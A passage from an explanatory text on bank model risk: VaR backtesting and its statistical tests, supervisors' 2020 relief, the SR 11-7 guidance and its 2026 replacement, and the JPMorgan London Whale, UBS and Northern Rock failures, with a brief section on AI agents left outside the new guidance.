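The line between imprecision and bad luck is not sharp. A model that estimates volatility from the past year will miss a sudden rise, and the bank can call this an unforeseeable market move. A supervisor could reply that a better model would have adjusted within days. The classification doesn't settle who is right, and the bank has money at stake in the answer.

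The Committee gave supervisors much less discretion in the red zone. Ten exceptions should normally raise the multiplier to four automatically, and the bank must start improving its model at once. The Committee allowed for one situation, a sudden and lasting change in how markets behave, which might by itself cause many exceptions. The supervisor could then simply require the bank to update its model quickly. The Committee wanted supervisors to use this allowance only in "the most extraordinary circumstances".

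### The relief of spring 2020

Such circumstances arose in March 2020, when the spread of COVID-19 caused a market crash. On the worst day, the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to fluctuate, rose by 24.9 points. Between 2007 and 2009, it had risen by more than about 7 points on only 1% of days.

In *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, Federal Reserve staff (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) counted 57 exceptions at nine systemically important US banks in the first quarter of 2020. The average was 6.3 per bank, compared with about 0.6 expected from accurate models over three months. Without relief, the resulting multipliers would have increased market risk capital requirements by about $3.3 billion, or 9% of the total.

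US supervisors prevented the increase. In March and April they let certain banks keep their multiplier from 31 December 2019, as the OCC's *Market Risk* (2020) bulletin explained on 1 May. The banks could keep it until the end of September. Meanwhile, supervisors collected data on the causes of the exceptions, and they eventually excluded every exception from 6 to 27 March. They still counted exceptions outside those dates, which mostly came from month-end valuation changes or from risks specific to one bank.

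To find out whether the models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues tested several simple VaR models on a portfolio divided equally between US shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best used GARCH, a method that raises its estimate of volatility after large price moves. Updated daily, it still had six exceptions in the quarter. A model based on the returns of the past year had nine, and a GARCH model with week-old data and parameters from 2019 had eleven. The banks averaged 6.3 on much more complicated portfolios, which compares well with these results. Abboud and colleagues conclude that unusual markets caused the exceptions more than deficient models did.

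Abboud and colleagues' evidence is good but leaves some room for doubt. They acknowledge that banks tend to set their VaR cautiously, which may have kept the number of exceptions down. With that safety margin, the banks' models should have done better than benchmarks without one, but they did about as well. The benchmarks also show that stale data and parameters can add several exceptions, and the paper cites research that trading desks' VaR models were slow to reflect new information during the crash. Some of the exceptions that supervisors excluded may therefore have been avoidable.

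Whether the relief was right also depends on what the multiplier is for. If it is a penalty for poor modelling, it should not rise when nearly every model fails together, but if it corrects for capital that has turned out too low, it should rise whatever the cause. The 1996 text supports withholding the penalty during bouts of volatility that almost no model could predict. Supervisors in 2020 also worried that higher requirements in the middle of a crash would make banks trade and lend less, deepening the downturn. They could also point out that the largest banks lost money on the positions they held at the start of each day but more than made up for it by trading during the day.

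Other supervisors achieved a similar result in different ways. The PRA's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let British banks offset the effect of new exceptions by reducing a separate capital requirement for risks that VaR leaves out. The PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) ended this arrangement from 30 September. The ECB (2020) compensated for the rise in the multiplier that depends on exceptions by lowering another that supervisors set by judgement.

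EU law did not yet give supervisors all the discretion that the Basel rules did. In June, *Regulation (EU) 2020/873 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) let supervisors exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from deficiencies in the model. It also asked the European Commission to consider whether they should have the same power in future crises.

The Swiss approach stayed closest to the principle that the bank must explain its exceptions. In April, FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, froze the number of exceptions that affected the multiplier at its 1 February level (*Exemptions for supervised institutions due to the COVID-19 crisis*, 2020). Banks still had to report new exceptions and analyse their causes within a month, checking in particular whether the exceptions would remain after a routine update of the model. FINMA kept the right to count them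 after all. It later made the exemption part of its normal practice, under which it may disregard an exception if the bank proves that the model's imprecision did not cause it.

In the United States, supervisors gave banks the relief first and investigated afterwards. That may have been sensible in a month when nobody had time to examine models, but it suspended the penalty for every eligible bank, including any with a poor model.

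### Testing how often and when exceptions occur

The Basel zones apply to one confidence level and a sample of about one year. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that works for any confidence level and any number of days. If a model has x exceptions in T days, and its VaR should produce them at a rate of p, the test statistic is:

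K = 2 × [x ln(x / (pT)) + (T − x) ln((1 − x/T) / (1 − p))]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. K is zero when the number of exceptions equals the expected number, and it grows as the actual number rises above or falls below that. In large samples, K exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time if the model is accurate, so testers usually reject a model when its K is above that value.

With seven exceptions in 250 days, the first term is 7 × ln(2.8), or 7.21, and the second is 243 × ln(0.972/0.99), or −4.46. K is twice their sum, 5.50, so the test rejects the model. With six exceptions, K is 3.56 and the model passes. With no exceptions, K is 5.03, and the test rejects the model because its VaR seems too high. An accurate model has an 8.1% chance of a year without exceptions, so the test's 5% error rate is only approximate with 250 days of data.

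With one year of data, the test is not much more informative than the Basel count. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) reports Kupiec's finding that the test detects a model with 97% coverage about 65% of the time with one year of data and roughly 90% with two. Waiting for the second year of data, however, leaves a faulty model in use for another year.

Neither the zones nor Kupiec's test depends on when exceptions occur. A bank with four exceptions on four consecutive days stays in the green zone, although its model was too slow to adjust to higher risk. Campbell points out that such a streak may worry a supervisor more than eight exceptions spread over time, even though the eight would raise the multiplier.

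Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, set out a framework that also covers timing. His independence test asks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception. Let n₁ be the number of days that follow an exception and k₁ the number of exceptions on those days. Let n₀ and k₀ be the same numbers for days that follow a day without an exception. For any group of n days with k exceptions, define:

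L(k, n) = k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)

This is the logarithm of the probability of the observed sequence if exceptions occur at the rate k/n, and a term with k = 0 counts as zero. The statistic compares two separate rates with a single common rate:

C = 2 × [L(k₁, n₁) + L(k₀, n₀) − L(k₁ + k₀, n₁ + n₀)]

Suppose the four consecutive exceptions fall in the middle of the year. Four days follow an exception, and three of them are exceptions. Of the 245 days that follow a quiet day, only one is an exception. C is then about 23.5, far above the threshold of 3.84. If the four exceptions are spread out so that no two fall on consecutive days, C is only 0.13. Kupiec's statistic is 0.77 in both cases, because it depends only on the total.

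A tester can check frequency and timing together by adding the two statistics and using a threshold of 5.99. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, tried this on 1,000 simulated samples in which volatility changed over time. One model he tested was a common type that takes its VaR from the previous 500 days' returns. Kupiec's test rejected this faulty model in 23% of the samples. The combined test rejected it in 33%, so the model still passed in about two-thirds of them.

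The independence test also checks only whether exceptions tend to follow one another on consecutive days, so it is likely to miss exceptions that tend to recur after a week. Campbell describes a later test that measures the time between exceptions. In one comparison, it detected an inaccurate model 46% of the time, against 28% for Christoffersen's independence test. However, it is harder to calculate, and a supervisor cannot check it with a simple table of counts.

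### The size of the losses

Every loss above the VaR counts as one exception, whatever its size. This makes the count a poor check on strategies that earn a little on most days and lose heavily on a few. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash that has a 0.1% chance of happening on any day. The crash is too rare to affect the 99% VaR. It has a 78% chance of not happening during the year, and if it happens once, it adds only one exception.

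Under the 1996 framework, supervisors should be more concerned about losses far above the VaR, but the multiplier depends only on the number of exceptions. Lopez proposed a score that also depends on their size. Each exception scores one point plus the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds the VaR. With a VaR of €233,000 and amounts in units of €100,000, a loss of €240,000 scores about 1.005 and a loss of €1 million scores about 60.

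To decide what counts as a high score, a supervisor needs to know how large losses should be on the worst days, and nobody does. Lopez suggested assuming a distribution for the bank's results, simulating 1,000 years from it, and checking how unusual the bank's score is among the simulated scores. This requires an assumption that the simple count avoids. In his simulations, the model based on 500 days of returns scored worse than the true model 51.5% of the time when the score included the size of exceptions, and 38% of the time when it only counted them.

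Testing the VaR at several levels is another way to get more from a year of results. Campbell suggests Pearson's Q test, a standard test that sorts days into groups and compares the number in each with the number expected. To calculate Q, the tester squares each group's difference, divides it by the expected number, and adds up the results.

If a model is accurate, an average of 2.5 of every 250 days should fall in the worst 1% of its predicted outcomes, 10 between the worst 1% and 5%, 12.5 between 5% and 10%, and 225 in the rest. Suppose a bank's actual counts are 4, 17, 18 and 211. Four exceptions would put the model in the green zone, but Q is 9.1, above the threshold of 7.81, because there are also too many moderately bad days. Those days add evidence, but their losses matter less. A model can be wrong about moderate losses and right about extreme ones, or the reverse, so this test may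 reject a model that is good enough for setting capital.

### Losses too rare to count

The Basel formula for credit risk is meant to cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability, so an accurate model would have one exception every 1,000 years on average. A supervisor would need 2,500 years of results to expect 2.5 exceptions, the number expected in the test of trading models.

Even a very bad model would be hard to detect. Suppose a bank's capital covers losses in only 99% of years, so that losses exceed it ten times as often as they should. There is a 90% chance of no exception in ten years and a 74% chance of none in thirty. A supervisor would need almost 300 years of results to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Over the same period, an accurate model would have a 26% chance of at least one exception, so a single exception would not prove that the model was wrong. The same arithmetic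 applies to any failure that is supposed to be extremely rare, including one by an AI system.

Combining the records of many banks helps less than it seems to, because a deep recession hits most of them at once. A hundred banks observed for ten years provide 1,000 annual results, but those results cover perhaps one or two recessions, and extreme losses depend mainly on how bad recessions can get.

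Supervisors can still test the parts of a credit model that concern ordinary years. If a bank predicts that 0.5% of 20,000 mortgage borrowers will default within a year, it expects 100 defaults and can compare that number with what happens. But defaults cluster, so if 250 borrowers default in a recession, the bank may have estimated the average rate badly, or estimated it well and had a bad year. The regulators' formula extrapolates from the average rate to the worst year in 1,000, and there are too few years of data to backtest it.

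## Separating those who build, use and check a model

Counting exceptions works only where results arrive quickly and often. For a loss expected once in a thousand years, or a newly built model, a supervisor depends on people who can examine the model itself and find its faults. *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, issued jointly in April 2011, explained how banks should organise those people. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, and it remained the American standard for fifteen years. Less than ten months after it came out, JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, approved a new risk model for a portfolio that later lost at least $6.2 billion.

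### Model risk and the inventory

The agencies defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. Methods that relied on expert opinion also counted if they produced a number. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model results.

A mistake at any stage, from the theory to the computer code, can make a model wrong. But a sound model can do just as much damage when it is used on cases it wasn't built for. Suppose a bank builds a mortgage model with data on salaried borrowers, and it predicts their defaults well. If the bank then starts lending to the self-employed and keeps using the model, the predictions for these new borrowers may be worthless, even though the mathematics is correct.

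Models can also fail together if they share data or assumptions, so the agencies wanted one person or team to keep an inventory of every model in the bank. Each entry should state the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the sources of its inputs (often other models) and whether it is working properly. It should also name the people responsible and give the dates of past and planned validations. An entry like this is the closest thing in banking paperwork to a description of permitted scope.

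### Who does what

The developer documents the model's purpose, justifies its theory and data, and tests it with extreme inputs to find where it stops working. The owner, usually the business unit that uses the model, is accountable for its use and performance. The owner must also report new or changed models promptly and give validators the information they need.

Risk control staff manage the validation. The Federal Reserve and the OCC wanted these staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use. The staff could let a business use a model temporarily without the normal validation, but only under other controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation. Internal auditors check whether all this happens, including whether the model inventory is complete and validations are on time. They also assess whether the validators are objective, competent and senior enough to be heard.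 Auditors who have helped to validate models should not assess the overall system.

Users can be good critics of a model because they know the business, but the agencies warned that they are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A trader whose positions must stay under a VaR limit will soon complain if the VaR looks too high, but may never mention that it looks too low.

The agencies' remedy was "effective challenge", which they said depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives if they don't work for the developers and if their pay reflects the quality of their reviews. They need technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Their influence comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers.

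Influence is the hardest of these to judge from outside, and the agencies suggested looking for cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. This test is useful because an organization chart can show that a bank has a validation department, but not whether the department has any influence. If the department has never stopped or changed anything, either the bank's models are very good or the bank ignores its findings.

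The 2011 guidance let developers and users do some of the validation work themselves, provided that someone independent reviewed it critically and did further checks. The agencies described independence as a way to align incentives and "not an end in itself". They were firmer about bad results, saying that a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, except under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. If the faults were too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

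### The three parts of validation

Validators start by checking whether the design makes sense for the model's purpose, which is called conceptual soundness. They review the theory, the data and the developer's reasons for choosing them, and compare the approach with alternatives. For the portfolio of shares and dollars in the first section, they would ask why the developer assumed that the two move independently.

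They would also vary the inputs to see how much the result changes. Raising the correlation between the shares and the dollars from zero to 0.1 increases the VaR by about 5%, from €233,000 to €244,000. A model whose VaR doubled after such a small change would be unstable, and the bank might have to limit its use or redesign it.

Ongoing monitoring begins once the model is in use. Validators check that the data feeding it are still accurate, that only authorised people can change the code, and that the system logs every change. The agencies singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. Validators also compare the model with other models, although two models can agree because they share a fault. If staff often override the model's results, and especially if the overrides are more accurate, the model probably needs revision.

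Outcomes analysis compares a model's results with what happened. Backtesting, one form of it, must use data from a period that the developer did not use to build the model. When a bank revises a model, it should run the old and new versions side by side. If the new version does not predict better, it probably needs more work. For models that forecast years ahead, the agencies recommended early-warning measures starting soon after the model is introduced, but did not accept them as a substitute for eventual backtesting.

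A bank needs all three checks because each misses faults that another can catch. A review of the theory will not find a mistyped formula, and backtesting will not find a missing risk that has yet to cause a loss. If a bank can't do one of the checks, usually for lack of data, it should record the gap, tell senior managers and add other controls. The agencies also expected banks to review every model at least once a year.

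### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. A small group of its traders in London also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Their positions became so large that traders at other firms nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. In early 2013, a JPMorgan management task force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations each published a report on the affair.

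In January 2012 the London portfolio pushed the whole bank above its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million, expecting a new model for the investment office to lower the bank's VaR by the end of the month. The office also wanted a new model because it thought the old one overstated the risk and because the Basel rules were changing.

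The new model's developer worked in the investment office. According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate report, he was rushed, had no experience creating VaR models, and worked for the traders instead of the risk managers. None of this broke the bank's rules. He had asked for more help but had not received enough. His model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data between them by hand every day. He and an employee who reported to him also operated the model.

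An independent Model Review Group outside the bank's investment office had to approve the model. The group noticed that the manual calculations were "error prone", and it did only limited backtesting because the office said it lacked the necessary data on past positions. The group still approved the model on 30 January, with a plan for the office to automate the calculations. The office never automated them, and the group did not make sure that it had. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the investment office, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

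Under the new model, the investment office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, well below its limits, and the traders kept buying. The face value of the credit portfolio grew from about $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March.

Part of the fall in VaR came from a spreadsheet error. The model estimated volatility from the relative change in default rates from one day to the next. The developer meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by their average, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so the spreadsheet halved each change it calculated. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, it would calculate a change of 0.2/4.2, or 4.8%, instead of 0.2/2.1, or 9.5%.

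Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank blamed this formula for only part of the problem. The task force could not determine exactly how much the formula error had lowered the VaR, partly because it was unclear whether the error affected every instrument. The office had also expected the new method to produce a much lower figure even without formula errors. Staff had found an earlier error in the model, but treated it as a one-off and did not search for more.

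On 10 May JPMorgan announced large losses and went back to the old model. It had told investors in April that the investment office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. Under the old model, the average was $129 million.

### What the validators could have caught

An independent reviewer checking the code could have found the formula error in minutes by working through one pair of default rates on paper. Backtesting should also have revealed an error that large, though more slowly. JPMorgan's reported VaR used 95% confidence, so losses should exceed it on one day in twenty. If the old VaR was right and results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed a VaR half as large on about one day in five. In two months of trading, the bank would expect eight or nine such losses instead of two.

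That calculation assumes the traders priced their positions honestly. The credit derivatives had no single public price, and the traders valued their own positions more and more generously as the losses grew. In July the bank reduced its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million, mainly because it no longer trusted those valuations. When a model's users can influence the results it is backtested against, the backtest is partly a test of their honesty.

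The spreadsheet was only partly to blame for the loss. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. In late February, another of the bank's models estimated that the credit portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was almost exactly right. A senior risk manager in the investment office dismissed its figures as "garbage". He was supposed to check the traders, but he trusted their view of the portfolio more than the model's warning.

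The task force heard that some other risk managers also did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The office's chief risk officer was new to the job just as the traders were building their positions. The OCC knew that VaR had fallen sharply after a change of model, and the Senate subcommittee criticised it for not asking why.

### The power to stop a model

JPMorgan's organisation chart showed the separation that the 2011 guidance recommended. The model's developer worked in the business, the reviewers worked in a separate group, and nobody could use the model without that group's approval. The reviewers were also competent enough to spot the weakness that later caused so much damage.

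The reviewers' next decision shows the limit of this separation. They had found that the process was error-prone, but they approved the model and left the people who wanted it to fix the process afterwards. Once the investment office had its lower VaR, it had little reason to spend money on automation. If the reviewers had required automation before approval, the office would have had a strong reason to finish it quickly.

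The timing of a condition therefore matters almost as much as the condition itself. The ECB also lets banks use models with known faults while they correct them, but it sets a deadline and can revoke its permission if the bank misses it. In the meantime, it can impose a more conservative calculation. JPMorgan could have done something similar by using the higher of the two VaR figures until the new system was ready, so that traders gained nothing from an unfinished model.

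Refusing to approve the model would have had personal consequences for the reviewers that are not visible in an organisation chart. The bank was over its limit, and its most senior managers knew this and expected the new model to solve the problem. To refuse in those circumstances, reviewers need both a separate reporting line and the support of someone above the trading business who is willing to leave the traders over their limit, and make them sell, while the reviewers finish their work.

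Giving validators an unconditional veto also has drawbacks. Validators can be wrong or slow, and they lose little when a useful model is delayed. The model already in use may be worse than the replacement they are blocking. This is a good reason to let someone more senior overrule them, but that person should have to do so openly and answer for the result. At JPMorgan, nobody had to overrule the Model Review Group, because it gave its approval.

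### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text is the attachment to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and is known as SR 26-2. The OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The new text is about half as long as the old one and keeps most of its ideas, including effective challenge, the three parts of validation and the need to check vendors' models, but many of the duties are softer.

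| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses theory to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods; not simple arithmetic or rule-based software |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Described as common industry practice |
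| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Possible if data are lacking or as a temporary exception, with other controls | Possible in circumstances such as an urgent business need, with other controls |
| Severe faults | Reject the model | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |

The change on independence is subtler. The agencies still ask for independent challengers, but they now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". In 2011 they similarly wanted banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. But they also asked for validators who generally had no part in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it was found valid, and for control staff with authority to restrict the model's use. The new guidance has no equivalent of either,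 although it mentions conflicts of interest between developers and validators.

The agencies also state that failure to comply with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes the same point, but says that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. This changes little formally, because under rules that the agencies adopted in 2021, guidance does not bind banks, and examiners should not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But by repeating this at the front of the document, the agencies signal to examiners and banks how much weight to give the rest.

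### For and against a looser approach

The London Whale supports the new emphasis on rigour over structure. JPMorgan had the right departments, but they did not prevent the losses. A small team anywhere in the bank that recalculated the VaR from scratch would have been more useful than a large one that filled in the approval forms. A bank that has to validate every minor model each year also has less time for the models that could cause it to fail. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that it did not require annual validation.

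Supporters can also point to the harm that caution can do. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the 2011 guidance was written to counter the risk of using bad models, while its replacement also recognises the risk of not using models. If slow validation makes a bank keep an outdated fraud model for another year, its customers are less protected from fraud during that year.

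An examiner can, however, check structure before anything goes wrong, because there is a definite answer to whether the validators report to the traders. The rigour of their review is a matter of opinion, and the bank will usually think well of its own review until there is a large loss. Validators have also lost a useful threat. Under the old guidance, they could warn a powerful trading desk that the examiners would object, but the desk can now reply that the agencies have promised not to criticise departures from the guidance.

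The exception for an urgent business need is especially hard to reconcile with the events of 2012, when JPMorgan's traders were over their limit and urgently needed the new model by the end of the month. The agencies suggest limiting a model's use or monitoring it more closely in such cases. But someone has to impose those controls on a business in a hurry, and JPMorgan failed to do so.

On balance, the agencies had good reasons to relax the rules for small banks and minor models, but those reasons are much weaker when a model determines how much risk its own users may take. The exclusion of simple spreadsheet arithmetic, at least, would not have exempted the Whale model, which ran on spreadsheets but used statistical theory.

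### AI agents outside the guidance

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers simpler forms. If a bank validated a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, then gave the scores to an AI agent that decides whom to contact and what to offer, the guidance would cover the scoring model but not the agent. The agencies say only that the bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for the agent.

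According to the American Banker article on regulatory silence, regulators left agents out because agents change too quickly for any fixed framework. The 2011 guidance also fits agents badly, because it describes systems that take in data and produce an estimate, whereas an agent may send an email or complete a payment. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a second American Banker opinion article, objects that bankers must now work out the difficult questions about agents by themselves. Rapid change makes detailed rules go out of date, but it is a poor reason to drop general ones. The principle that someone other than the builder should check a system, and be able to stop it, doesn't depend on how the system works.

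Examiners have not waited for new guidance to ask about AI. By June 2026 they were doing so during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that they already have usable tools. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks. The OCC's November framework for examiners includes parts on extending model risk management to AI and on independent challenge.

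How far examiners can press a bank is in dispute. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The policies cover much more than model risk, but they affect the examiners who oversee it. The senator worries that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-related risks.

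The OCC wrote in its April 2026 bulletin that the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. By early December, there was no public sign of the request.

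## How approved models failed in 2007 and 2008

Years before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, supervisors had evidence from banks' own records that approved VaR models worked badly in turbulent markets. Those records looked reassuring for most of the period they covered.

### The record before the crisis

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) compared the VaR figures of six large US banks with their daily trading results, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. At 99% confidence, accurate models would have produced about 36 exceptions. The banks had 16, and 14 of those fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed.

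| Period | Trading days, all six banks | Exceptions expected | Exceptions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 1998 | 385 | 4 | 14 |
| The rest | 3,255 | 33 | 2 |

Losses on those days could far exceed the VaR. At one bank, they exceeded it by an average of 5.8 standard deviations of its daily results. If results followed a bell curve, a loss even one standard deviation beyond the 99% VaR would occur about once in ten years. Yet five of the six banks had three exceptions or fewer in the whole period, so the count alone would have kept them in the green zone.

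For most of the period the VaR figures were too high. At four banks, the average VaR was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days. Part of the gap arose because the banks' results included fee income and the VaR did not. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit as a rough correction, the exception rate rose to about 1%, but the exceptions clustered even more in the autumn of 1998. Some banks also overstated VaR by adding up the figures for separate portfolios, as if all the portfolios would do badly on the same day.

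The rules gave banks a further reason for caution, since the backtest penalised too many exceptions but never too few. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, listed this one-sided penalty among the causes of this caution. The three most cautious banks had less modelling experience and generally used less sophisticated models. A VaR three times too high is a poor guide to what a bank is risking, even if a supervisor might not mind the extra capital, and its clean record is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a crisis.

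Berkowitz and O'Brien also built a rival model for each bank using GARCH, which reacts quickly to large price moves. Each GARCH model used only the bank's past daily results, not its current holdings. The GARCH models still had exceptions on about 1% of days, and their average VaR was lower than that of the bank's own model at five of the six banks. In the autumn of 1998, the GARCH VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions. The changes in the banks' own figures ranged from a 20% fall to a 30% rise.

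The rival model couldn't replace the banks' models, because it couldn't be used to identify dangerous positions, and its exceptions also clustered at some banks. But the comparison suggested that the banks' detailed models, which included thousands of interest rates and prices, were missing something simple about how volatility changes. Regulation contributed by requiring VaR to reflect at least a year of past data, which ruled out a quick adjustment.

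### Exceptions after June 2007

The pattern of 1998 recurred on a larger scale. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined five unnamed large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007 the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was roughly twice what it needed to be.

From June 2007, as the market for mortgage securities began to collapse, three of the banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. Ten exceptions in a year of 250 trading days are enough to put a bank in the red zone. At these rates, the first three banks would each have about 7 to 10 a year, the fourth 12 or 13, and the fifth 25.

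Over the quiet years and the crisis combined, the exception rate at four of the five banks was statistically indistinguishable from 1%. Those banks' models would have passed a test like Kupiec's, which uses only the total number of exceptions. Tests based on when the exceptions occurred rejected the models at all five banks, because nearly all the exceptions came during the crisis.

O'Brien and Szerszen tried GARCH models here too. These had fewer exceptions than the banks' models and no clustering, but exceptions still occurred on more than 1% of days, and the models overreacted to single large losses. The three better banks' own models were better than the GARCH models at predicting which days would bring larger gains or losses, so knowing the current positions helped even when the VaR was far too low overall.

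### How UBS came to hold $50 billion of "riskless" securities

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down $42.8 billion on mortgage and related securities in 2007 and the first half of 2008. By April 2008 its write-downs were the largest of any bank, according to AP's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008). That month UBS published a report explaining the losses to its shareholders, based on an inquiry by its own lawyers and internal auditors with help from outside firms (Global Custodian, *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*). Its supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, then investigated separately and agreed with UBS on every important point. Most of the detail below comes from the public summary of that investigation, *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

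The biggest losses came from collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make one, a bank gathers securities backed by loans, here mostly mortgages to Americans with weak credit, and divides the income from them into slices. The lowest slice takes losses first, then the next one up, so the top slice, called super senior, loses money only after all the others are wiped out. Rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, gave the top slices AAA, the highest grade.

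Super senior slices paid so little interest that they were hard to sell, so UBS's CDO desk kept the ones it created and bought others. UBS had an excellent credit rating and lent to all its businesses on the same cheap terms, which let the desk earn a small margin on each slice. The desk needed an enormous quantity to make the trade worthwhile, and it held about $50 billion by the time the crisis began.

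Suppose past prices gave these slices a daily standard deviation of 0.02%, a figure invented for illustration. A $50 billion position would then have a one-day 99% VaR of about $23 million and a ten-day VaR of about $74 million. With a multiplier of three, the required capital would be $221 million. UBS eventually wrote down $21.7 billion on its super senior holdings, almost a hundred times as much. The supervisor confirmed that the real positions needed very little capital because of their ratings.

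Hedging made the position look smaller still. For some slices, UBS bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses, then treated the slices as fully hedged. If a $1 billion holding lost 30% of its value, this protection would cover $20 million to $40 million, leaving UBS to lose at least $260 million. The main risk reports omitted these holdings because they showed senior managers only what remained after hedging, and staff regarded the positions as "VaR neutral". For other slices, UBS relied on specialist bond insurers and did not allow for the likelihood that they would weaken just as the securities they insured lost value.

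### What the risk controllers accepted

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that anyone at UBS had knowingly ignored the danger or taken incalculable risks for a bonus. In Colliard's terms, this looks like honest error rather than a hidden model. The people who built up the positions trusted the bank's risk controls, and the controllers accepted the traders' assumptions, above all that a AAA rating meant the same thing for a CDO as for a company or a government. That assumption was wrong because, when many mortgages fail together, the lower slices of a CDO can disappear quickly and leave the top one exposed.

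The approval process offered little protection. Most business lines had no ceiling on the face value of such securities. The desk sought approval for some of its hedges one transaction at a time, after it had acquired the slices, which made refusal difficult. Traders pressed controllers daily for quick decisions, and the controllers tended to check as quickly and as little as possible. UBS admitted that its market risk controllers had not sufficiently "challenged" the CDO desk, as Lanka Business Online reported. US supervisors later tried to address the same weakness with "effective challenge".

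Some UBS staff had identified part of the problem. After losses at the bank's in-house investment business, Dillon Read Capital Management, internal auditors told a risk committee that the lower slices protecting a CDO's top slice could erode suddenly. The committee asked for a thorough review of whether the investment bank had similar positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. UBS's research analysts were publishing pessimistic reports on US mortgages and questioning whether models could value the securities, although they too expected the AAA slices to hold up. The stress tests could have revealed the problem without these warnings, but staff had rejected harsher assumptions for their risk simulations as unrealistic.

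UBS held even some of its emergency reserves in asset-backed securities. Varma points out in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* that the bank started buying these securities in late 2002 or early 2003, after its credit controllers downgraded Japan and its treasury traders had to cut their Japanese government bonds. The traders assumed they could sell the securities within a month at an acceptable price. They couldn't do so when they needed to, and the bank wrote down $1.99 billion on its liquidity reserve.

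### Northern Rock and the risk its models left out

Northern Rock was the fifth-largest mortgage lender in the UK, with assets of more than £100 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). Its customer deposits were not enough to fund its growth, so it borrowed from other banks and investors and sold securities backed by its mortgages. It got over 70% of its funding from these wholesale markets, compared with about half at its rival HBOS, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%*.

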